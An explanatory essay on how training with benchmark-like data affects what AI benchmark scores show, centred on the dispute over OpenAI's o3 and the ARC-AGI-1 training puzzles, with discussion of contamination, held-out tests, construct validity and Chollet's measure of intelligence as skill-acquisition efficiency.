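# Training on Benchmark-Like Data and the Question of General Skill in AI Models

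## What a benchmark score claims, and how a model can be prepared for it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. The tasks might be school mathematics problems, faulty programs to repair, or visual puzzles. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, and readers tend to take a score as evidence of an ability. For example, they may take a good result on a set of mathematics problems as a sign that the model can reason mathematically.

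Developers know roughly what the well-known benchmarks contain and can train a model on similar material before the test. In the best-known case, OpenAI's experimental model o3 scored up to 87% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, after training on some of the puzzles that the benchmark's makers had published for practice. Does this preparation invalidate the score? If people disagree, could the model's performance on tasks nobody prepared it for settle the question?

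### The parts of a benchmark

Most machine learning benchmarks divide their data into a public training split, which developers can train on, and a held-out test, which is used only for scoring. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states the rule for the training split as "Anything goes on the training set." This division is decades old. The textbook *Fairness and machine learning* (2021) notes that TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings first released on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had one.

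Test questions are kept out of training because a model can answer a question it trained on by recalling the answer. If the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, and the model has seen none of them, the share it gets right is a fair estimate of the share it would get right among all other questions from that source. For a true success rate *p* and *n* independent questions, the standard error of this estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a model that would solve 80% of all questions from the source will usually score within about 4 percentage points of 80% on a test of 100. The estimate is fair whether the model trained on a hundred examples or a million, as long as the test questions were not among them.

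Statisticians did see a weakness in held-out tests. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) described competitions in which teams could submit a model repeatedly and see its score on the same held-out questions each time. A team that keeps every change that raises its score will slowly fit its model to those questions. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, found little evidence that this had distorted results, so a held-out test seemed to be enough protection.

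Language models upset this arrangement because they learn from text that companies collect from the internet in bulk. A test that anyone can download may end up in the training data by accident, and outsiders usually can't check. Some benchmark makers responded by hiding their questions better, as in the ARC-AGI series. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first edition in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs the series. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The first edition has four sets of puzzles.

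| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training split | 400 | Everyone | Training |
| Public test | 400 | Everyone | Developers' own check of a finished system |
| Semi-private set | 100 | ARC Prize, and outside companies' models during a test | Scoring commercial models |
| Fully private set | 100 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | Scoring competition entries |

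The public test depends on developers' good faith. The instructions for *ARC-AGI-2*, the second edition of ARC Prize's benchmark, ask developers not to look at these puzzles while building a system, and not to keep adjusting it based on its test score. The semi-private set removes that temptation, but a commercial model runs on its owner's computers, so the puzzles have to be sent there. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep any test data, but concedes that some puzzles may still leak over time. With a fully private set, "the code comes to the tasks", as *Continual-ARC* (2026), a newer benchmark on the same plan, puts it, so a competitor's machine never receives any puzzles to store.

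Hiding the test questions is still the standard remedy. The US standards agency NIST also chose datasets that developers cannot access for the testing program it opened in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy stops a model from recalling the test questions, but a developer can still train it on thousands of others just like them.

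### Where benchmark-like data enters training

Training material that resembles a test in format, content or scoring, without containing its questions, is benchmark-like data. It can enter at several stages.

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Each error slightly changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The training text includes puzzles and exam questions because they are part of the web. Developers may also add such material on purpose. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists models whose developers mixed instructions or question-and-answer templates into the pretraining text. It also describes a less visible method, in which a developer can try several mixtures of ordinary text and keep the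 one that gives the best benchmark scores. This is targeted training even if no document in the mixture looks like a test question, because the developer chose the data to raise a score.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer can use worked solutions to questions in the benchmark's public training split, or to new questions in the same style.

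In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task. It tries the task several times, and a grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt. Training then shifts the model's weights towards the attempts that scored well. The task, the grader and the simulated workplace around them make up an RL environment. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a software project with a bug, where the grader runs the project's own checks to see whether the repair works. They note that the popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of much the same kind of task. An environment can therefore share a test's way of scoring as well as its subject. Successful attempts can also be used later as examples for fine-tuning.

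Some systems keep learning during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes test-time training, in which a system fine-tunes its weights on a new task's examples before answering. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, those examples are the solved pairs of grids that every test-taker sees, so the method uses no forbidden information. The long written reasoning that many current models produce before answering, by contrast, does not change their weights.

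A model can also be prepared for a test without training. The software around the model during a test, called the harness, determines what the model sees, remembers and can do, and a programmer who knows the test can build good strategies into it. The ARC Prize Foundation's report on the third edition of its benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), treats such a harness as equivalent to training on lookalike tasks, because in both cases the score partly reflects human effort to prepare for this one test.

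### Degrees of preparation

These routes allow anything from no preparation at all to possession of the answers. The table runs from least to most.

| Degree | Example | Usual standing |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | The model meets its first grid puzzle in the test | Allowed |
| Familiarity with the format | The pretraining text includes many multiple-choice questions on all sorts of subjects | Allowed |
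| The official training split | The developer trains on the 1,000 puzzles published for that purpose with ARC-AGI-2 | Allowed, with some dissent |
| Synthetic questions modelled on the split | A program turns out 100,000 new grid puzzles in the style of the published ones | Unsettled |
| RL environments modelled on the test | The model practises repairing software under the same kind of grader as SWE-bench Verified | Unsettled |
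| Paraphrased test questions | The training data poses a test problem again in different words | Contamination |
| The test questions themselves | The training data contains the test, word for word | Contamination |

Contamination means the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data, whether or not anyone put them there on purpose. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test questions of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in a training set for the open model Olmo 3. The Olmo team had included them by mistake and has since corrected the error. Researchers agree that a developer who knowingly trains on test questions or close copies of them is cheating. ARC Prize warns that anyone who targets its evaluation sets may have their score removed and, at worst,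 be permanently banned.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, to use knowledge of the test task in training. A model that has never seen a multiple-choice question may fail a history test because the format is unfamiliar, even if it knows the history.

ARC Prize explicitly allows developers to train on its official training split, and says the puzzles are there to teach the format and the basic concepts the test assumes, such as what counts as an object. Yet the forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* calls this cheating. The complaint makes more sense if the concern is what readers infer from the score. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "task contamination", taken from earlier work, for cases where a benchmark's training examples appear in a model's pretraining data. Readers might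 assume the model was new to the task when it had already seen examples of it. On this view, developers mislead readers if they present the score as the model's first encounter with the task, but not if they report that the model trained on the split.

Synthetic questions are harder to classify, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats them differently in its competition and on its leaderboard. Its 2025 competition gave first place to NVARC, a team from the chip maker Nvidia that relied heavily on synthetic data. For the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, the foundation classes training on many synthetic lookalikes as "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to discount whatever such training adds to a score. The competition rewards open methods that solve the puzzles, while the leaderboard is meant to show the public how well models handle problems they weren't trained for.

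The worry behind the stricter rule is scale. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on its own successful reasoning, potentially across millions of puzzles. If the hidden test closely resembles the published puzzles, the model will have practised something close to most of the hidden ones, even though no test question leaked. The foundation believes this has happened to its first two editions, whether by design or as a side effect of ordinary training, and it deliberately made the third edition's hidden tasks unlike the public ones. RL environments modelled on a test raise the same problem, and a large trade in training tasks has grown up there with no agreed rule on how closely a task may resemble the test. NIST wrote in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that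 consistent practices for AI evaluation in general were "only beginning to emerge".

Even a lookalike and a paraphrase can be hard to tell apart. Developers do look for copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by shared wording, near-duplication and meaning. But similarity in meaning is a matter of degree. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one of their examples, the test question asks for a function to flatten a nested list (a list that contains other lists), and the training document solves the same problem with different code. An exercise in an ordinary programming textbook could meet that definition, and few people would call it cheating for a model to learn from the textbook.

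The number of similar problems a model has seen also matters, but the table leaves it out. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to reason to solve another problem of that type, while the second may need to do little more than recognize a familiar pattern.

### The narrow claim and the broad claim

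Whether preparing a model for a benchmark spoils its score depends on what people use the score to claim. They may claim only that the model does well on questions like those in the test, or more broadly that it has the general ability the test is named for.

Suppose a benchmark called a test of logical reasoning consists entirely of zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house and keeps which pet. A developer trains a model on 100,000 computer-generated zebra puzzles, and it then solves 95 out of 100 new ones that nobody outside the testing body has seen. But the model is no better than before the training at finding the gap in a legal argument or drawing up a timetable that satisfies a dozen constraints. The score is accurate and there was no contamination, so the narrow claim that the model can solve new zebra puzzles is true, but the broad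 claim that its high score shows general skill at logical reasoning is false.

Measurement specialists discuss this gap as a matter of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to define that concept precisely before they test, because the definition limits what they can conclude from the result. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites critics who argued in 2021 that broad claims about benchmarks routinely go further than the tasks behind them. It adds that even a well-supported verdict on a model's ability does not show how the model will perform in practical use.

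A held-out test statistically supports only a narrow claim, that the model will perform similarly on further questions from the same source. Concluding that the model is good at "logical reasoning" needs other support. For a model without special preparation, people could argue informally that some wider ability is a reasonable explanation for its success on unfamiliar puzzles. If a model has practiced heavily on similar puzzles, that practice could also explain its score.

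So whether preparation invalidates a score has to be judged separately for each claim, and also for comparisons between models. Two accurate scores can still give a misleading ranking if one developer prepared its model more. Hardt's essay compares this to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a stronger one who did not.

The second question concerns transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by training on another. Transfer is near if the two tasks are alike, as with two kinds of grid puzzle, and far if they are not, as with grid puzzles and software repair. If training on zebra puzzles had taught the model to reason, its timetables should have improved too. Timetables count as evidence only if they are an untargeted task, meaning one that neither the training data nor the developer's choices were aimed at. Outsiders who cannot see the training data often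 have trouble establishing that.

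## The dispute over o3 and the ARC-AGI training puzzles

OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024, where the president of the ARC Prize Foundation presented the model's score on ARC-AGI-1. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It scored far above any earlier OpenAI model, and many viewers took this as a sign that general machine intelligence was near. People have argued ever since about how much of the score came from training on the benchmark's published puzzles.

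### How an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle works

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually gives about three example pairs of grids, according to ARC Prize. The same hidden rule links the two grids in each pair, and the solver applies it to a new grid. Each grid has between 1 and 30 cells on a side, and each cell has one of ten colours (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*). The solver gets two tries, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

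Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gave his hosts two puzzles during the livestream. The exchange appears in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine-made transcript of the event. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw that the rule of the first puzzle was to put a dark blue square in the empty space. Mark Chen, who led research at the company, got a harder one, which required counting the coloured squares inside each yellow square and then drawing a border of that width. Kamradt explained that no other puzzle would involve the same task, because the test is meant to show whether a model can learn a new skill on the spot.

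People see the puzzles as coloured squares, but o3 received them as rows of digits, one for each colour. If 8 is light blue, 1 is dark blue and 0 is an empty cell, a small light blue square with a missing corner might read "8 8" on one line and "8 0" on the next. Filling the corner with dark blue would change the second line to "8 1". The largest grids have 900 digits, and the model has to keep track of which digits are above which.

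The public training split is meant to teach the basic concepts that Chollet and colleagues call Core Knowledge. These include the idea of an object, basic topology and simple arithmetic with whole numbers, and children typically learn them before the age of four. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) adds that the training puzzles are meant to be fairly easy and the test puzzles harder. A solver trained on this split should therefore have learned the concepts the puzzles use, but it still has to work out each puzzle's hidden rule.

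### The scores, and what OpenAI said about the training

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results at two levels of computation. The model made 6 attempts at each puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher level, which used about 172 times as much computation. Mitchell understood the final answer to be the most common grid among the attempts.

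| Puzzles | 6 attempts each | 1,024 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set (100) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public test (400) | 82.8% | 91.5% |

OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, scored at most 32% on the same semi-private set, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison copied down in *Live blog* (2024) during the event.

The foundation labelled the model "tuned" in its report because OpenAI had trained it on 300 puzzles, or 75% of the public training set. OpenAI had shared no further details. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) worded this differently, giving the figure as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset".

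The second wording, taken literally, would be much more serious. The foundation elsewhere counts 800 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which matches the training split and the public test combined. Three quarters of 800 is 600, and the training split holds only 400, so at least 200 puzzles would have to come from the public test. That would have inflated the public scores, though not the semi-private ones. The later post is probably just a shortened version of the earlier wording, since both give the same percentage and attribute it to OpenAI. OpenAI's documentation doesn't settle the matter. Its system card for the o3 it later released describes the training data only in broad terms, such as information publicly available on the internet.

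Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *o3, Oh My* collects further statements that OpenAI staff made on social media. Rhythm Garg, who worked on the model, wrote that the ARC puzzles were "a tiny fraction" of what o3 trained on and that the team did no extra fine-tuning for ARC on the final version. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, asked whether anyone had ARC-like problems in mind while designing the training. Garg said no, and described ARC as one of many tests that staff found useful for monitoring progress. Brandon McKinzie, also of OpenAI, denied that clever prompting had raised the score and said the prompt was just a format that looked clean.

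The livestream was less clear about the company's aims. One speaker, apparently Chen, called ARC-AGI "a benchmark that we've been targeting". Altman then started to say that OpenAI hadn't done specific work for it, but didn't finish the sentence. The speaker may have meant only that the company had long wanted a good score. Either way, o3 had trained on the benchmark's own practice material, so ARC-AGI-1 was not an untargeted task for it.

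Garg's "tiny fraction" is surely accurate, since 300 puzzles would be a tiny part of any large model's training data, but it is a poor guide to how much the puzzles helped. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt the same puzzle many times, and OpenAI has not said how often o3 saw these puzzles or at what stage of training. Small amounts of data can also help a lot on ARC. Some of the best entries in the foundation's 2024 competition relied on test-time training with altered copies of a single puzzle's few example pairs.

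### The arguments over the score

Chollet, who wrote the foundation's report, called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. In his account, earlier language models mostly retrieved a stored procedure that fitted the prompt, so they failed when a puzzle needed a new combination of procedures. He speculated that o3 built such combinations during the test by searching through possible chains of reasoning. He told critics that the public training set was meant for training, and that as far as he could tell OpenAI hadn't generated synthetic puzzles to raise the score. He did not think o3 was a general intelligence. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2.

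This defence depends on how different the hidden puzzles are from the published ones. If each hidden puzzle needs a rule that no published puzzle teaches, practice on 300 of the published ones can't supply the answers. But practice could still help indirectly. One commenter in an online debate about the result compared ARC to a non-verbal IQ test. Such tests have a recognizable style, and someone who studies enough of them picks up rules of thumb that apply to many puzzles but are much narrower than general intelligence.

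Mitchell had liked the benchmark because a solver was supposed to need little or no training on this kind of puzzle. The winners of the 2024 competition had already disappointed her by altering the training puzzles to make more of them and fine-tuning on the enlarged set. o3 apparently had no such enlarged set, although she wasn't certain. Her bigger question was whether o3 solved the puzzles with the concepts they were designed to test. She recalled a neural network from the AI company DeepMind that had learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well. When other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed. It had learned to match patterns of pixels to moves without learning what a paddle was.

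She proposed testing o3 further on variants of the same puzzles and on problems that use the same concepts outside ARC. If o3 understood symmetry, for example, it should recognize symmetry elsewhere. These tests would help assess the broad claim about reasoning whether or not the training was within the rules.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules. But he objected that OpenAI's presentation could lead an ordinary viewer to think the model had taken the test without practice, as a person would, when it had trained on what he believed were hundreds of examples. He also complained that the charts made the advance look larger than it was by leaving out other groups' results, including one from MIT that fell about halfway between o1 and o3. And he repeated a criticism by Brenden Lake of New York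 University that the benchmark's name should never have included "AGI". That criticism applies more to the foundation than to OpenAI, because the name implies a broad claim regardless of how any model scores.

The LessWrong post that accused OpenAI of cheating was mainly about comparing o3's score with those of earlier general-purpose models. Its author assumed that those models had not trained on ARC puzzles, and argued that the comparison therefore needed a caveat. The author also thought that a general intelligence would work out how to approach such puzzles without being given practice, and suggested that if o3 could do as well without that training, OpenAI would have published that score.

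Others replied that OpenAI had used only part of the training set, and had used it for its stated purpose. One pointed out that nobody had complained when an earlier champion trained only on ARC puzzles and kept training during the test. Another said that most advances in machine learning involve some change in data, so nearly every record would need the same caveat. A further argument was that people also need practice before they can do most valuable jobs, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. The author apologized for the word "cheating" and put it in quotation marks, but stood by the point about comparisons, and suggested separating scores that draw on human-written example problems from scores that don't.

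The suggestion is a good one, and OpenAI could easily have stated the training plainly on the livestream. The inference from OpenAI's silence is weaker, since a company might leave out a result because it is embarrassing or because nobody ran the test. thezvi saw the small number of puzzles as a point in OpenAI's favour and thought the real complaint was about presentation. Marcus, on the other side of the dispute, said something similar.

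### What the scores can show

The semi-private set has only 100 puzzles, so the standard error of a score near 75.7% is about 4.3 percentage points. The same model could easily have scored 70% or 80% on another 100 puzzles of the same difficulty. Mitchell thought a test of this size was too small to support strong conclusions.

The test set is big enough to show that o3 improved on o1. The gap between o1's 32% and o3's 75.7% is almost seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with people is much less certain. Kamradt told viewers that o3's score of 87.5% was above a human threshold of 85%, but that margin is smaller than the score's standard error. According to Mitchell, the 85% was an estimate from the easier training puzzles. Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64% for people on the public test.

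The report describes the semi-private set as a check for overfitting, which here would mean that o3 did better on public puzzles because it had somehow been fitted to them. At the lower computing level, o3 scored 7.1 points higher on the public test. The standard error of that difference is about 4.7 points:

√(0.757 × 0.243 / 100 + 0.828 × 0.172 / 400) ≈ 0.047

A difference of about one and a half standard errors often arises by chance. At the higher computing level, the gap shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.6. The hidden puzzles may also be harder. So the gap is weak evidence of overfitting.

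Comparing scores on the two sets is even less useful for settling the argument about the training split. If o3 learned general habits for solving ARC puzzles from those 300 examples, both scores would rise, and the gap between them might not change. The comparison can reveal that a model has seen the public test, but it can't measure the benefit of practising on similar puzzles.

Some critics suspected that OpenAI had also seen the semi-private puzzles. The company's servers had processed them when o1 was tested on them. But the critics pointed only to OpenAI's commercial motive and offered no evidence that it had kept the puzzles or trained on them.

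### The missing experiment

An ablation could have measured what the training contributed. OpenAI would train two versions of o3, identical except that one never saw the 300 training puzzles, and ARC Prize would test both on the same hidden puzzles with the same number of attempts. If the version that never saw the training puzzles scored 72%, training on them would hardly have mattered, but if it scored 35%, that training would account for most of the advance over o1.

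The foundation said in its December report that it had not yet tested a version of o3 without the ARC training. Mitchell wondered in a footnote whether such a version could do as well. Marcus called this the key test and said Chollet had publicly agreed that it would have been the best thing to present. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published the comparison since. The foundation revised the prices in its report in December 2025, but the sentence about the untested model is still there.

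With only 100 puzzles, even this experiment could have detected a large effect of training but might have missed a small one. If the two versions got different results on 15 of the puzzles, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be almost 4 percentage points. Adding the 400 public test puzzles would have roughly halved this error, provided neither version had trained on them.

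The closest substitute for an o3 not trained on the puzzles is the version OpenAI released as a product in April 2025. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not directly trained this version on ARC-AGI, although the foundation thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. The foundation now calls the December model o3-preview to distinguish the two. The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. At medium effort it returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and the foundation marked the other seven wrong. Had it answered all seven correctly, it would have scored 60%.

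The drop from 75.7% looks like the effect of removing the ARC data, but several other things changed too.

| | o3-preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ARC puzzles | 75% of the public training set | None directly, some indirect exposure likely |
| Underlying model | An early version | A different model |
| Computation during the test | Up to 1,024 attempts per puzzle, at an estimated cost of $26 to $4,560 each | Less available; $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at medium effort |
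| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Product tuning | Not yet tuned as a product | Fine-tuned for chat and other products |

Any of these could have changed the score. More computation helped o3-preview, which gained almost 12 points on the semi-private set when it made more attempts. The released model might have shown a similar gain at high effort, but it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles at that setting. It got 82% of those right, and ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first.

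A developer can't easily remove the effect of particular examples once a model has learned from them, so the released o3 must have come from a separate training run or from a copy saved before training on the ARC puzzles. Some commenters concluded that OpenAI had specially adapted o3-preview to the benchmark. That is possible, but a company might also retrain a model before release for reasons unrelated to ARC.

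In the April tests, the released o3 beat o1's best result by 21 points, about three times the standard error, without direct training on the puzzles. A good part of the improvement over o1 therefore probably didn't depend on that training, unless indirect exposure had the same effect. But o3-preview scored about 23 points higher than the released model at medium effort. The training contributed less than that if the other changes all made the released model worse at ARC, and could have contributed more if some made it better.

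ARC-AGI-2 doesn't settle the dispute. The released o3 scored below 3% on it. In December, one critic had already cited Chollet's low forecast for that test to argue that o3's gains came only from the ARC training. But ARC-AGI-2 is much harder by design, so a model could have become much better at unfamiliar problems and still fail nearly all of its puzzles. Later models have scored far higher.

### How o3 reaches its answers

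The jump in scores may also have come partly from o3's ability to read the puzzle grids as text, which has little to do with practice or reasoning. The AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar, whom thezvi quotes, found that language models do much worse on larger grids, although size makes no difference to people. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, the small model o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. He thought o3 was the first model that could reliably handle grids of the usual size as text. The ARC training might also have helped o3 read the grids, by giving it practice with long blocks of digits.

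Mitchell co-wrote a study with Beger and colleagues that tested her question about concepts more directly. They gave the released o3 a set of 480 puzzles called ConceptARC, which use the ARC format but are easier. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside" or "above". The model had to produce the grid and state its rule in words. The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended idea.

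With text input and medium effort, o3 got 77% of the ConceptARC grids right on a single try, and 76% when it could also run programs. People got 73%. This model had no direct ARC training, so it had some real ability with new puzzles in this format, although ConceptARC dates from 2023 and o3 might have seen parts of it.

In the version of the test with programs, about 28% of o3's correct grids came with a stated rule that was wrong or that relied on a coincidence in the examples. One puzzle asked the solver to pick out a shape lying on a patterned background. o3 looked for the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, which worked for all the examples but would fail if the pattern included the shape's colour.

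The corresponding figure for people was 8%, but it covers only the rules the researchers could classify. For about another 20% of the correct human answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to judge. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, the human figure would also have been about 28%. The researchers call the difference suggestive. They also can't be sure that a model's stated rule describes how it found the answer, although the rules generally matched the grids it produced from text.

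o3's accuracy fell to 6% when it was shown the same puzzles as images, or to 29% if it could run programs. It often misjudged the size of the grid. But when it could run programs, it stated the intended rule in about 27% of the cases where it got the grid wrong.

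## Having a skill and being able to acquire skills

The underlying question in the argument over o3 was whether solving ARC puzzles is the same as being able to learn to solve unfamiliar problems. François Chollet had distinguished the two five years earlier in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the puzzles. He thought most AI tests measured skill, meaning how well a system does at a particular task. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills.

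### How developers buy skill

Chollet objects that a developer can "buy" a high skill score, for example by building knowledge of the task into the system. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. The people who wrote those operations drew on their own understanding of the puzzles, so they deserve some of the credit for the score.

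The other way is to add training data. With enough examples, nearly every test question will closely resemble one the system has already seen, and the system can succeed by adapting the nearest stored answer. It may then fail on a question unlike any of the examples. ARC Prize says on its website that unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can hide how well a system generalizes.

A skill that a model gains from training on data for a particular task is still a skill, and Chollet doesn't deny that it can be useful. But it is poor evidence of how well the model will do on a new task that the developer hasn't yet trained it for.

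### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, what it was shown and how far the test goes beyond the training. His formula, slightly simplified, is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ *V* × *G* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Three of the four terms refer to the "solution" of a task, which is the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen level of skill. Chollet measures information by algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Suppose the solution is 1,000 lines long, but a programmer who could reuse the system's own code would need to write only 800 new lines. The system then started with 20% of the solution.

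| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *V*, value | How much the evaluator cares about reaching the chosen level of skill at this task |
| *P*, priors | The share of the solution that the system contains before training |
| *E*, experience | The relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution |
| *G*, generalization difficulty | The share of the solution still missing when the system's priors are combined with the shortest program that handles the training examples |

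A task contributes nothing if the system never reaches the chosen level of skill. The full formula also accounts for the courses of training that could bring the system to that level, weighting each by its likelihood.

Experience (*E*) is an amount of information, so it doesn't always grow with the number of examples. A practice puzzle that repeats what the system has already learned adds nothing to *E*. But if the system failed to learn from the puzzle the first time and has to see it again, the same information counts twice, so a slow learner can have an *E* well above 1.

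Suppose two systems both reach 80% on the same hidden puzzles, one after 300 practice puzzles and the other after 3 million. We treat the whole puzzle set as one task with a value of 1. The other figures below are invented.

| | 300 practice puzzles | 3 million practice puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the hidden puzzles | 80% | 80% |
| Priors, *P* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience, *E* | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Generalization difficulty, *G* | 0.6 | 0.1 |
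| *G* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.6 | 0.025 |

The first system scores 24 times as high on Chollet's measure, although the two would tie on a leaderboard. The second system scores lower because it needed more information and because its training covered so much that it had little left to work out. The gap is much smaller than the 10,000-fold difference in the number of puzzles because most of the 3 million puzzles taught the second system nothing new.

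A third system might contain a complete solution written by its programmer. It would need no practice and could score 100%, but its *G* and its measured intelligence would both be zero.

The number of practice puzzles alone isn't enough to place a real model in this table. o3 also trained on 300 ARC puzzles, but its other training data may have contained a lot of relevant information. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a programmer using the name mvakde, describes a cleaner case. Its small network learned from only about 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, with no text from the web, and scored 44% on the public test.

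Even this network had priors. Its design built in an assumption about layout by encoding each cell's position in three dimensions. When mvakde replaced this with a single dimension, the score fell 20 points to 24%. The system in *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) goes further, treating the grids as pictures and using a network designed for images. It too was trained only on ARC data, and it scored 60.4%. Together, these results suggest how much a designer's choices can contribute before a system has seen any examples, though neither gives a value for *P*.

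### New to the system, or new to its developer too

Chollet also ranks systems by how far they can go beyond what they already know. At the lowest level, a program that has worked out every position in tic-tac-toe doesn't need to generalize, because no position is new to it. A program trained on many photographs of cats and dogs shows local generalization if it can label new ones. A household robot with broad generalization could make coffee in any kitchen, coping with things its makers had not foreseen. Extreme generalization, for which Chollet's example is human beings, means handling entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

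An ordinary held-out test checks only local generalization, which is why it supports only the narrow claim.

A question can be new to a system but not to the person who built it. A programmer might study the published ARC puzzles, notice that many involve symmetry, and write a routine to detect it. If the program then solves a hidden symmetry puzzle, that puzzle was new to the program, but the programmer had anticipated puzzles of that kind. Chollet calls this system-centric generalization. He uses "developer-aware generalization" for success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

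A developer who knows only a test's format may still be able to prepare a system for most of what is in it. If a model trains on synthetic puzzles in the ARC format, the hidden puzzles are still technically new to it, but its developer has had it practise on many like them.

Chollet's 2019 paper advised benchmark makers to avoid tasks for which people can generate new data at will, so that nobody can practise before the test. The first two editions of ARC-AGI turned out not to meet that condition, as the winning team in the 2025 competition showed with its synthetic puzzles.

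Commercial models also show signs of training on the format. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Its training data almost certainly included material about ARC, which is unsurprising for a public benchmark. Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't tell how much this exposure raised the model's score.

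The foundation also looked at how much people can improve a model's score if they know the test's format. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, it hired researchers to build harnesses, which are software around existing models. The researchers worked with three of the games, and the foundation then tested their harnesses on games they had not seen. On a version of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

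The foundation takes this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But by its own account, neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness did carry over to one new game and failed on the other. The example better supports the more modest claim that software people wrote with this kind of game in mind can take the same model from total failure to near-perfect play. You couldn't tell from the score alone how much those people had contributed.

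The foundation has made the hidden games unlike the public ones and now publishes a much smaller share of the test. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard gives every model the same short prompt, without a harness. These measures can't keep the test new forever, because developers now know that the games use a 64×64 grid and a few simple controls, and they will learn something about the format of each further edition too.

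### Can anyone calculate it?

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given result. *P*, *E* and *G* therefore cannot be calculated for a real model, so the invented figures in the table above could not be replaced with measured ones.

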